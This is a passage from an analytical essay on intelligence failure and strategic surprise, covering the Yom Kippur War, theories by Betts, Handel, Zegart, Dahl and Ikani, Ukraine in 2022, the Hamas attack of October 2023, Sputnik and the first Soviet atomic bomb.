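Marwan's warning in London is the main difficulty for the theory that he was a double agent, because it started the Israeli mobilisation that Sadat needed to delay. His defenders can argue that a loyal Egyptian would have kept quiet for ten more hours. His accusers can reply that such a late warning did Egypt little harm and protected his credibility. The explanation of the surprise doesn't depend on which side is right, because Marwan's reports of the Egyptian thinking behind the Concept were accurate when he made them.

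### The "special means of collection"

Israeli leaders also thought they would get reliable warning from the "special means of collection," secret listening devices on Egyptian communications lines. Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) repeats a description of them as battery-powered taps on telephone and cable connections buried in the sand outside Cairo, which could also pick up conversations in the rooms with the telephones. Commandos had to enter Egypt to change the batteries.

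In May, Israel's listening devices had helped to show that Tahrir 23 was only a drill. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* recounts that this success convinced senior officials they would get at least 48 hours' notice of a war. That summer the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment. To protect the rest, military intelligence switched it on only occasionally, and only Zeira could authorise its use.

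In the first days of October, several of Zeira's subordinates asked him to turn on the devices, and he refused. His superiors believed the devices were working. Elazar later told a colleague that he had twice asked Zeira whether all sources were in use, and that Zeira had said yes. On 5 October Dayan asked whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines. "Totally quiet," Zeira answered. When the Commission told the minister Israel Galili that the devices had not been on all the time, he said he was "shocked, not surprised".

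Zeira disputes this. He says he has a document showing that the devices ran for more than nine hours, from Thursday night until Friday at 11 a.m., and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis also found a telegram listing the lines the operators had monitored. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit in charge of the devices, says they were on only for a technical check, which had ended hours before Dayan asked his question. Even by Zeira's account, the devices were off for most of the critical week.

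In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), Bar-Joseph calls this misunderstanding the "missing link" between Israel's wealth of information and its failure to mobilise. It explains how well-informed people could stay calm. They took silence on the lines as evidence against war and weighed it against the evidence of tanks and bridges.

But silence is evidence of peace only if the devices are on and an attacker would discuss his plans on those lines. The devices were off for most of the week, and the Egyptians probably would not have discussed their plans on those lines anyway. Kipnis says the Egyptians knew Israel was listening and sent the order to turn the exercise into an attack in paper envelopes, delivered by hand. Noam Shapira, an intelligence officer who worked on Egyptian communications, believes the devices would have added nothing to what Israel already had. If he and Kipnis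 are right, a full week of listening might have made Israel's leaders more confident that no attack was coming, and given them better reason to think so.

### What the Agranat Commission found

The government set up the Commission in November 1973 under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. It heard 90 witnesses and published an interim report on 1 April 1974. The report blamed the failure of warning on three causes:

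- Senior intelligence officers held stubbornly to the Concept after it had become obsolete.
- Zeira had promised the army enough warning to call up the reserves in an orderly way, and the army built its defence plans on a promise he had no grounds to make.
- The research department received numerous warning reports before the war and misread them, because it was ready to explain the deployments as defence in Syria and an exercise in Egypt.

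The second cause gets less attention than the first, but it did more to turn a wrong estimate into a military crisis. Because commanders relied on the promise, they had no detailed plan for the regular army to hold both fronts alone. In *Israel's Intelligence Assessment before the Yom Kippur War* (2010), Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev, who had run the research department, considers which kinds of assessment an intelligence service should not be asked for.

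The Commission also criticised Israel's reliance on a single body to evaluate intelligence, which meant ministers never saw a competing estimate. It called for Zeira, Shalev and Elazar to be removed from their posts. It faulted Elazar for not recommending a partial mobilisation at the start of the week, when the enemy's forces were already on full alert.

Shlaim accepts much of this but thinks the Commission relied on hindsight, dwelling on the signals that proved true and giving too little weight to the many that had pointed the other way.

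The Commission cleared the politicians, reasoning that a defence minister need not order more precautions than his military advisers recommend. That standard is defensible for the days before the war, but it doesn't cover the morning of 6 October, when Elazar wanted to mobilise 200,000 reservists and Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000. Meir overruled Dayan, and the Commission praised her for it. JTA reported the reaction to the Commission's leniency under the headline *Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment*. Public anger led Meir and Dayan to leave office.

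### Rival explanations

The Commission attributed the failure mainly to a fixed paradigm, a theory so well established that people fit new evidence into it instead of using the evidence to test it. This explains why so many competent officers interpreted the bridges and minefields the same way. It also fits the record of Shalev, who told the Commission that he had treated the Concept flexibly, although his department's papers never departed from it.

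A paradigm does not explain why Zeira kept the listening devices off, because his subordinates in the same department shared his assumptions and still wanted to check. Raz makes this point too in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, and also argues that Dayan secretly knew the devices were off and wanted the Arabs to strike first. Dayan's question about the Egyptian lines counts against that theory, unless he asked it to mislead the others in the room.

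Bar-Joseph instead points to Zeira's personality. He and the political scientist Rose McDermott argue that some leaders have a strong need for cognitive closure, meaning that they want a definite answer and dislike ambiguity. Scholars in an ISSF roundtable on their book generally welcomed its attention to individuals. The Commission had described Zeira in similar terms, as brilliant, very self-confident and ready to act as the final arbiter on intelligence. When it asked why he had not consulted Elazar about the devices, he replied that it was not in his nature to pass decisions upward. Zeira's personality persuasively explains his refusal to check, but it explains the estimate itself less well, because the Concept was in place before he took over in 1972.

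Another explanation is Egyptian deception. Shlaim contrasts Wohlstetter's account, in which ambiguous evidence causes surprise, with that of Barton Whaley, who studied Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union. Whaley argued that a good deceiver makes the evidence less ambiguous by giving the victim a clear but false story. In 1973 the story was that Egypt was weak and holding an exercise. Shlaim's examples include an item planted in a Lebanese newspaper about neglected Soviet equipment near the canal, Egypt's welcome for American peace efforts in September, and Syrian tanks dug in as if for defence. The Israelis saw the preparations in detail, but the deception worked because it offered them an interpretation they already preferred. This explanation therefore depends on the Concept more than it competes with it.

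Ben-Zvi and Oren both doubt that misreading Arab intentions was the main problem. Ben-Zvi argues that most Israeli leaders had accepted by 5 October that war was coming, but still underestimated how well the Arabs would fight. They knew about the new Soviet anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles but did not see how badly these would hamper the Israeli air force. Signs of immediate intent, such as the Soviet airlift, were sudden and hard to ignore, whereas Arab military capability had improved gradually, and each small improvement seemed consistent with the old belief that the Arabs were weak.

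Oren uses this to argue that the politicians were at fault. In his view, the assumption that mattered was that "the regulars will block", meaning that even without reserves, the standing army could stop a joint attack and then punish the attackers. Meir's government therefore saw little need to mobilise early or to offer Sadat a withdrawal that might have prevented the war. Kipnis largely agrees. He especially blames Dayan for believing that Sadat would first give secret diplomacy a chance, and he adds that an election was only weeks away.

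The minutes of 6 October support the military half of this argument. Dayan had an authentic warning by then and still thought a limited call-up would be enough, although fewer than 200 Israeli tanks on the Golan faced 1,400 Syrian ones. The diplomatic half mostly concerns why there was a war rather than why it came as a surprise. Ben-Zvi also makes the leaders sound more certain on 5 October than they were. They suspected an attack, but the responsible service told them it was improbable, and they did not call up the reserves. Even Elazar, who pressed for a large mobilisation the next morning and got it, did not recommend one that day. The intelligence estimate delayed Israel's mobilisation, and overconfidence made the delay seem acceptable.

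### Compared with Pearl Harbor

INSS (2025), the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, contrasts Pearl Harbor, where concrete warnings were lacking, with attacks such as that of 1973, where analysts misinterpreted reliable warnings. In Hawaii the fleet's intelligence officer could not say where the Japanese carriers were, and no intercepted message mentioned the raid, whereas Israelis on the canal could see the bridges. Kahn's remedy for 1941, more spies and codebreakers, would have done little for Israeli officers, who already had excellent sources but interpreted the reports through a theory. Until the last night Israel lacked only the exact hour of the attack, and it could have called up its reserves knowing much less.

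## Can better intelligence prevent strategic surprise?

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), by the American political scientist Richard Betts, set the terms of the dispute over whether intelligence reform can prevent surprise. After the 1973 war, Israelis proposed giving the prime minister an intelligence adviser, strengthening the foreign ministry's research department and creating a central evaluation unit. Betts noted in a footnote that the United States already had a counterpart to each. It had long had a Director of Central Intelligence, a research bureau in the State Department and an Office of National Estimates, but American intelligence had also failed in 1973.

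### Why Betts thought failure inevitable

Betts thought reforms could make intelligence errors rarer but that some would always remain. An E-International Relations essay applying his theory to September 11 describes three obstacles behind this view.

- Evidence is ambiguous, because there is too little of it or because there is a lot and it conflicts. Analysts who simplify it hide the uncertainty from leaders, while analysts who pass it on leave leaders to rely on instinct.
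- Judgement is ambivalent. Analysts who face conflicting evidence hedge, and a leader can then pick out whichever part of the estimate suits an existing policy.
- Reforms atrophy. They cost time, effort and money, and officials let them lapse when they see no practical benefit. A reform meant to catch a rare disaster has nothing to show for itself in most years.

Betts blamed intelligence failures mostly on the leaders who read intelligence, less on analysts and least on collectors. "Intelligence failure is political and psychological more often than organizational," he wrote, as quoted in Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence*. In Vietnam, for example, the CIA tended to judge military operations more pessimistically than the armed services carrying them out, and policymakers tended to prefer the more optimistic judgments.

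Stalin is the extreme case of a leader who dismissed accurate intelligence. Barton Whaley counted 84 warnings available to him before Germany invaded in June 1941. Betts writes in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that Stalin believed he could avert the invasion by avoiding defensive measures that Hitler might find provocative. Other leaders lack the time to read the intelligence they receive. Betts, who was briefly a junior member of the National Security Council staff, recalled that even he never managed to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his job.

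### Cures that cause new faults

His best-known paradox concerns the sensitivity of warning systems. An agency that has just missed an attack is likely to require less evidence before raising an alarm. It then misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and the officials who receive them learn to wait for something more definite. Wirtz quotes Betts as saying that greater sensitivity reduces the risk of surprise but increases false alarms, "which in turn reduces sensitivity".

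After the false alarm in May 1973, General Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he failed to sway his colleagues. E-International Relations quotes a description of the American system in the summer of 2001 as "biased toward sounding the alarm", yet the government did not repeat the general alert it had mounted before the millennium celebrations. Planning for the worst case also weakens warnings, because no threat stands out when officials treat them all as urgent.

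Analysts know about this effect, and the CIA's training aid on surprise lists the fear of crying wolf among the reasons they keep quiet. Leaders have a similar fear. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out that a policymaker who acts on a mistaken warning visibly loses political capital and damages relationships. But the paradox is weaker where responding to a false alarm does little harm. Police who follow up a false tip lose an afternoon and will probably follow up the next one, whereas a government that calls up its reserves for nothing has disrupted its economy and may have alarmed its enemy.

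A second paradox is that leaders can go wrong by trusting finished analysis either too much or too little. In 1973 officials disregarded raw reports of war preparations because analysts had judged war unlikely in their finished estimates. Based on that case alone, a reasonable rule would be for leaders to read the raw reports themselves. But that rule would have done harm the following year, when American officials concentrated on the latest raw reports at the expense of refined analysis. A Senate committee found that this had contributed to their failure in the Cyprus crisis.

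The same thing happens with secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists (2007), citing Betts's later work, describes how reformers restricted the sharing of secrets between offices after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames turned out to be a Soviet spy, then demanded more sharing after September 11. Both reforms addressed real faults. Betts concluded that sensible reformers make small changes, because nobody can perfect one part of an intelligence system without damaging another.

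He was also sceptical of devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against the prevailing estimate. Leaders may discount an objection when they know that somebody was required to make it, and eventually they may discount sincere objections too. Or the procedure may give a poor argument more weight than it deserves. When several agencies are asked for competing views, leaders who are not experts have to choose between experts, and may choose the answer they like.

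### Handel and Kam

Betts's argument is mostly about the victim, but the strategist Michael Handel added a reason that involves the attacker. Handel studied the Yom Kippur War and summed up his pessimism about preventing surprise attacks in five paradoxes, though he thought the lessons of 1973 could soften the effects of an attack. His "risk paradox" is central to *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024). The riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. A weak state or group cannot win an ordinary fight, so it is drawn to plans that work only if the stronger side is absent or asleep. The stronger side hears of such a plan and dismisses it as absurd.

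Surprise is harder to eliminate than an ordinary analytical error because an enemy who learns what his opponent considers absurd can choose a plan that the opponent will dismiss. Deception is also easy, because the enemy only has to persuade the opponent that he is not reckless.

Ephraim Kam, an Israeli scholar, drew on psychology to reach a similar conclusion in a 1988 book about surprise attack from the victim's side. He argued that predicting a war is harder than any other kind of strategic estimate, because individual errors of judgement, group pressures and organisational obstacles reinforce one another. Reforms usually address only one of these problems.

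All three arguments support the claim that some surprises will happen, but none shows how many. Betts accepts that intelligence succeeds much of the time, and an interview with him on War Room, a podcast of the US Army War College, begins with the observation that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but attract less attention. Surprise can therefore be inevitable even if intelligence rarely fails, and a single success cannot refute the claim that it is inevitable. For a government deciding what to spend on intelligence, it is more useful to ask how far a given reform would lower the rate of failure.

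### Zegart on organisations

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks Betts is too lenient on the agencies. In *Spying Blind* (2007) she identified 23 occasions when the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the September 11 plot, and attributed these missed chances to the agencies' structure, culture and incentives. She also found that governments had fully carried out only 35 of 340 recommendations for intelligence reform that commissions and study groups had made in the decade before the attacks.

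The Phoenix memo supports her side. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona warned about the number of men from the Middle East attending flight schools there and asked for an investigation. The memo circulated inside FBI headquarters but never reached the bureau's director, the White House or the CIA, and nobody combined it with other reports. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, had announced in 1998 that the intelligence community was at war with al-Qaeda, but he had little control over the budgets and priorities of most of its agencies.

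The evidence that leaders already knew about the danger supports Betts's view. Presidents Clinton and Bush both understood that Osama bin Laden was a threat. A briefing for Bush on 6 August 2001 mentioned likely targets and methods, yet his cabinet did not meet to consider a draft policy on al-Qaeda until 4 September.

Slow policy explains why airports and borders were no better defended that summer, while the missed opportunities Zegart describes explain why nobody caught these particular hijackers. Her work is also less optimistic than the word "fixable" suggests, since she describes agencies that resist change and a political system that seldom forces them to change. Wirtz repeats a related complaint by Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, that reorganisation can leave old problems intact and send them "to live in new residences".

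### Dahl on prevented attacks

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, objected that scholars studying this question had looked mostly at failures. A scholar who finds warning signs before every failure may conclude that officials ignored them, but that conclusion needs a comparison with attacks that officials stopped. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) quotes Dahl's view that this gap had led the field to misunderstand why intelligence fails.

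Besides Pearl Harbor and Midway, Dahl compared al-Qaeda's bombing of two American embassies in East Africa in 1998 with a 1993 plot to blow up landmarks in New York, which the FBI stopped. Before the embassy bombings, officials had general warnings about terrorism, and the ambassador in Nairobi had asked for a safer building. In New York, an FBI informant among the plotters recorded them preparing their bombs. Dahl also collected 176 plots against American targets over about 25 years that had failed or been foiled. Informants, tips from the public and ordinary police work stopped most of the foiled plots, while imaginative analysis played little part.

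He concluded that broad strategic warning cannot explain success, because it was present in the failures too. In the successes, leaders received precise warning of a particular attack and were ready to listen.

Wirtz objects that finding good signals before a success does not show that they were missing before the failures. He also argues that evidence may be clear because an enemy planted it, and that Dahl's standard is so demanding that few warnings could meet it. Before September 11, officials knew who would attack and why, and believed that the attack was close, but did not know where it would come or what form it would take.

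Wirtz's strongest point is that acting on a mistaken warning is less risky against terrorists than against states. Officials who arrest an innocent suspect risk bad publicity and perhaps the exposure of a source, but if they act against a foreign army on poor evidence, they may start a war. The 176 plots therefore show how precise warning works when the risks of responding are low, and they may be weak evidence about attacks by states.

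Precise warning of an attack by a state has also failed to produce action. In July 1990 Charles Allen, the US intelligence officer responsible for warning, reported that Iraq would soon be able to occupy much of Kuwait, and took satellite images of the build-up to the National Security Council. The George H. W. Bush administration had about eight days to act but did nothing to prevent the invasion. Dahl's theory can accommodate this because it requires receptive leaders as well as good warning. But if the only sign that leaders were receptive is that they acted, receptivity does not explain why they acted. To avoid this circularity, a researcher has to measure receptivity beforehand, for instance by how leaders had treated earlier warnings from the same source.

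*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* contains a broader version of the objection. According to research it cites, American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but leaders failed to recognise the warnings because these conflicted with their policies. "Unambiguous" is too strong for Tet. One memorandum described much of the offensive two months before it began, but analysts lacked tactical warning.

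### Bar-Joseph and McDermott on individuals

Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott argue that receptivity to warnings depends heavily on who is in charge. They studied the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950 and the Yom Kippur War. In each case, scores of warnings reached senior people, and particular individuals blocked them or explained them away. Stalin suspected that the warnings were provocations and surrounded himself with flatterers, so only the bravest officials brought him bad news. In the Israeli case, they point to General Zeira's need for definite answers.

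They pair each failure with a later success by the same country in the same war. This holds many things constant, but, as with Pearl Harbor and Midway, the country was already at war by the time of its success. The remedy is also hard to apply, because the rigidity that historians can diagnose in a leader after a disaster may look like decisiveness beforehand. Governments can at least avoid giving one person a veto over what others may check. Israel gave Zeira such a veto when it let him alone decide whether to switch on the listening devices.

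### Ikani's degrees of warning

Nikki Ikani, a scholar of intelligence at Leiden University, argues that part of the disagreement comes from sorting cases into successes and failures. An agency may analyse a threat correctly and report it clearly to leaders who ignore it. Calling the whole process a failure encourages reform of the part that worked. She instead grades three parts of the process separately, each from full success to complete failure.

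| Grade | Analysis | Communication | Leaders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Accurate judgement of the threat | Effective delivery to decision makers | They accept the warning, consider action and have time to act |
| Near success | Minor inaccuracies | Minor delays | Some uncertainty, but effective options remain |
| Moderate success or failure | Incomplete or partly wrong | Delay or confusion that narrows the options | Bias or low receptivity, but some action |
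| Significant failure | Inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Limited action |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | No effective communication in time | No understanding, options or agreement, so a late response or none |

Ikani applies the scheme to Britain's warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Performance often varied between parts of the process, and the parts could conflict. For example, issuing warnings faster gives analysts less time to get them right, and simplifying a finding to persuade a minister may make it less accurate.

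Betts had described such trade-offs in general terms, while her grades show where one occurred. They do not show how often leaders are to blame, because that would require grading a large, representative set of cases. The grade also depends on what the warning was about and who received it, as the invasion of Ukraine shows.

### Ukraine, 2022

American intelligence warned that Russia could invade Ukraine in February 2022 and that President Putin would decide at the last minute. The Biden administration fully accepted the warning, which closely matched what happened. Ikani counts this as a warning success even though the invasion went ahead, because her test is whether leaders receive, understand and consider a warning in time. Washington heard and believed a correct estimate, which Betts's article might lead one not to expect.

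The French and German governments heard persistent American warnings but remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians attacked and had a difficult journey home overland. Ikani attributes much of the disbelief to earlier American mistakes, above all the claims about Iraqi weapons nearly twenty years before, but also Washington's surprise at how fast Kabul fell in 2021. This resembles Betts's paradox of sensitivity, because an American false alarm about Iraq made allies less responsive to a correct warning about Russia.

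American agencies were much less accurate about the war itself. Officials expected Russian forces to take Kyiv within days. In March 2022 Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. Satellite photographs of tanks near a border don't show whether soldiers and civilians will be willing to resist them. The error mattered because a government that expects a country to collapse in a week has little reason to send it weapons that take months to arrive.

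The same agencies therefore did well at predicting whether Russia would attack and badly at predicting what would follow. The first judgement fit Dahl's conditions well, since the warning was specific and the president was receptive, but this did not prevent the attack. Police can stop a bomber by arresting him, whereas the United States could publicise Putin's plans and threaten sanctions, but he could still choose to invade.

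### Israel, 2023

On 7 October 2023, thousands of Hamas fighters broke through the fence around Gaza in some 30 places, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. Israel had spent fifty years learning from the surprise attack of 1973, and its intelligence before this attack was again very good. Wirtz reports that Israel had obtained a copy of the invasion plan, code-named Jericho Wall, at least a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas was training for at least part of the plan. Soldiers who monitored the border reported that Hamas was studying the fence and rehearsing ways through it.

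Officers did not dispute most of these reports, but they thought Hamas was incapable of carrying out the plan. Days before the attack, they judged that it could breach the fence in only a few places. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that planners had assumed an invasion from eight points at worst, while Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. It also found that the army had wrongly believed that Hamas was deterred and preferred quiet. In November 2025, after reviewing the army's inquiries, a panel of retired officers under Major General Sami Turgeman judged several inadequate and described a systemic failure that had begun years before the attack.

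Hamas encouraged the mistake by discussing the raid only through couriers and secure landlines, and by using lines it knew Israel was monitoring to talk about a decision not to renew hostilities. Those conversations reassured Israeli leaders in 2023, as silence on the Egyptian lines had in 1973.

After 1973, Israeli military intelligence tried to prevent this kind of error by setting up a devil's advocate unit, known by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra*, roughly "the opposite is likely". Its officers write papers against the prevailing estimate and can send them directly to the head of military intelligence and other decision makers. Israeli press reports say that the head of the unit warned in September 2023 that Hamas might start a confrontation. The estimate did not change, either because readers discounted the unit's warning, as Betts had predicted, or, if the reports are wrong, because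 the unit failed to challenge the estimate.

The unit may still be useful despite one failure, because any estimates it corrected are probably still secret. But Israel had dissent in 2023. The analyst who warned in July had no official duty to disagree, and officers dismissed that warning too.

Dahl could rightly reply that Israel still lacked the date, and that a precise warning on the evening of 6 October might have saved many lives. But the plan showed how Hamas meant to attack, and the army could have used it to strengthen the border permanently. The army had no plan of its own for a large surprise attack, and on the day of the attack its border units were at half strength because of the Sabbath and a religious holiday.

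Both cases are consistent with Betts's modest claim that intelligence services with excellent sources and repeated reforms still fail. His view that leaders make the crucial mistakes fits Israel less well. In 2023, as in 1973, much of the dismissal of warnings took place inside the military, and it remains unclear whether civilian officials ever saw the Jericho Wall plan. This gives some support to Zegart, because whether such a document reaches a minister depends on organisation.

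Wirtz also identifies an error that more information or an extra office for dissent might not have corrected. Israeli officers asked whether Hamas could fight its way past an alert army, and correctly concluded that it could not. But they used this conclusion to dismiss warnings of an attack, and the army would be alert only if someone believed those warnings. They needed to ask what Hamas could do if the warnings failed and nobody was ready.

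## Who was surprised by Sputnik, and how does surprise by technology differ from surprise attack?

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. It was an aluminium sphere slightly larger than a basketball, and it did little more than transmit a beep. It harmed nobody, but it alarmed Americans because a rocket that could launch a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers had been telling him for more than two years that the Soviet Union was working on a satellite and might launch one first, but newspapers and members of Congress accused the CIA of failing to warn him.

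### What the government knew

Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, reconstruct the warnings from declassified files. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an assistant to the CIA's director, advised his superiors that either the United States or the Soviet Union could almost certainly launch a small satellite within three years. He wanted the United States to launch first for prestige, and he thought an unanticipated Soviet capability would seriously threaten national security. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, an earth sciences research programme running from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union announced similar plans soon after.

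That December the intelligence agencies gave their first joint forecast, in a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet missiles. They thought the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence believed Moscow could launch one in late 1956 or early 1957 if it cared greatly about being first and spared no expense. In March 1957 the agencies judged in a new Estimate that the Soviet Union would probably try hard to be first and could orbit a satellite before the end of the year.

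The Soviets hardly hid their plans to launch a satellite. At a conference in 1956, someone asked the Soviet delegates whether they would announce the launch date, and they answered that American radar would spot the satellite within minutes. In the summer of 1957, a Soviet scientist told the press that the launch would come "in the next few months", and another told a colleague that it would be in September or October.

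Analysts still could not give a date. In April 1957 they saw signs of an approaching launch but could not tell whether the Soviets were preparing a satellite or testing an intercontinental ballistic missile. On 30 September the CIA circulated a report from a scientific conference in Washington, where a Soviet delegate had said the satellite was still undergoing tests. Sputnik went up on the last day of the conference. Eisenhower therefore had strategic warning but no tactical warning.

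### Why the United States came second

In 1955 Eisenhower's administration chose the Navy research laboratory's satellite proposal, Vanguard, over a rival Army proposal to use its existing Redstone rocket. Vanguard could carry better instruments, but two of its rocket stages were still under development, and it would not be ready before 1958, a year later than the Army's proposal.

Eisenhower had several reasons to accept the delay. He wanted the satellite to look peaceful, and Vanguard was an unclassified project that would not expose military technology. He also did not want satellite work to slow the Army's and Air Force's missiles. He hoped, too, that a scientific satellite would establish "freedom of space", the principle that any country could fly over another's territory in orbit. The United States could then send up reconnaissance satellites without a legal dispute. Sputnik helped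 establish that principle, because it crossed the United States many times and Washington did not object.

Eisenhower gave little weight to prestige, although his advisers had raised it repeatedly. The National Security Council policy he approved in May 1955 noted that the first country to launch a satellite would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits". Nelson Rockefeller, then one of his assistants, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". In April 1956 Herbert Scoville, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, sent his director several memoranda on what the country would lose by coming second. Karl Weber, who wrote an internal history of Scoville's office, complained that for Eisenhower "Time was a secondary factor!"

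Eisenhower expected a Soviet satellite but misjudged how people would react to it. He thought that a later, better American one would make up for it. His mistake was less foolish than it looked in October 1957, because a government that had diverted missile engineers to win a satellite race might have gained prestige but weakened its defences.

### Did the CIA really predict it?

Ryan and Keeley claim there was "no surprise and no intelligence failure" among officials, but they were defending their own employer. Ryan was a CIA analyst and Keeley was on its History Staff, according to Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017). The agency made the same claim when it released its Sputnik papers in October 2017. In CIA's *Sputnik* (2017), a statement for the anniversary, Director Mike Pompeo described the launch as "stunning the public, but not America's leaders".

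The documents show only that analysts had judged that the Soviet Union *could* launch a satellite in 1957, not that they had predicted it *would*. In 1958 the CIA's own reviewers were proud that the estimate had come true, but conceded that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". Another internal review found that the March 1957 estimate rested more on educated guesses than on facts.

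On 27 June 1957 the CIA's scientific office published an article titled "Soviet Preparations for Early Launching of an Earth Satellite", but its text was hedged. Eight days later Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, wrote to the Pentagon that his analysts lacked the evidence even to give a probability for the date. The CIA's online summary of the collection therefore goes too far in stating that the office reported in June that a launch was imminent.

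But Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, recalled that her unit knew by May 1957 that the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October. By her account, Colonel Jack White, who chaired the committee that could have told policymakers, refused to circulate the reports because they came from the Soviets, whom he never believed. Page bet him a case of champagne that the satellite would go up, and won. She may have overstated what her unit knew by May, since the earliest surviving report with a similar launch date is from July. Still, if she was right about White, the agency had something close to tactical warning and one officer blocked it.

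Langan Riekhof and Lin disagree with the CIA's historians and count Sputnik as a surprise to the United States, in the same group as DeepSeek. They argue that Americans were surprised because a supposedly backward country had launched a satellite first. This describes the public well but fits less easily with their own definition, under which a surprise is strategic only if it catches the responsible policymakers unprepared. Eisenhower was prepared for a satellite but not for the reaction to it. Sputnik meets their definition if the planning assumption it overturned was his belief that coming second would not matter much.

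### From Sputnik to the missile gap

At a press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Few people believed him. He was confident partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown him that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles, but the flights were secret and he did not mention them. In November Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he declined. Most members of Congress knew no more than the public, because the CIA had briefed only a few senior members on the satellite. One congressman who had not been briefed accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch".

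The United States soon showed that it had not been far behind. An Army rocket put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, and a Vanguard satellite followed in March. The launches did not calm the public, and the government made larger changes. In 1958 it founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pursue advanced military technology. Congress created NASA to run civilian space flight and funded the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The CIA set up a task force on guided missiles and began consulting the companies that built American missiles.

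ARPA, later renamed DARPA, continued after the alarm over Sputnik faded. In the 1970s it worked with the Air Force on aircraft that Soviet radar would struggle to detect. *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a National Academies report for the US Army, treats the resulting F-117 as a technological surprise that the United States inflicted on others. Sputnik thus led to lasting investment in research, which would have been useful even if the Soviet lead in space had turned out to be brief.

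Belief in a missile gap was a less useful result of Sputnik. Many Americans inferred from the satellite that the Soviet Union was also far ahead in missiles. After the launch, experts who reviewed the CIA's work told Dulles that the United States was "lagging by two to three years" in experience with ballistic missiles. American analysts thought the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about mass production of missiles.

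The missile gap did not exist. The Soviets had tested an intercontinental missile before the Americans, but they deployed only a handful of their first model, which was large and slow to prepare for launch. From August 1960, American reconnaissance satellites photographed far more Soviet territory than the U-2 had covered. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

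The error was to treat a successful test as evidence of a large arsenal. A single launch shows that engineers can build a working rocket, but it gives little evidence of how many rockets the country's factories will produce or whether its leaders will pay for them. Uncertainty about the number was reasonable in 1957, when the U-2 had covered only part of the Soviet Union, but people raised a false alarm when they took the highest plausible figure as a forecast.

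### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, eight years before Sputnik and earlier than American analysts had thought possible. Accounts differ on how much earlier. Langan Riekhof and Lin put it at five years or more, Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* at nearly three years, and History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* at one to four years.

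In CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), dated 6 July, the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 at the earliest and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviet test came about ten months before the first date and nearly four years before the second. The figure of "at least five years" is therefore wrong, although Langan Riekhof and Lin cite this document. Hillenkoetter used the more flattering comparison when he told a congressional committee that he had been off by only "a few months", and the committee's chairman then read out the 1953 date.

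*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) and a collection of the declassified papers edited by Burr (2009) show how the forecast developed.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only one method of making bomb fuel | Mid-1953 |

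As Steury observes, the forecasts became more precise and less accurate. Analysts had little direct evidence, so they based their forecasts on the uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the known high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. Analysts concluded that shortages would slow the programme, but they did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

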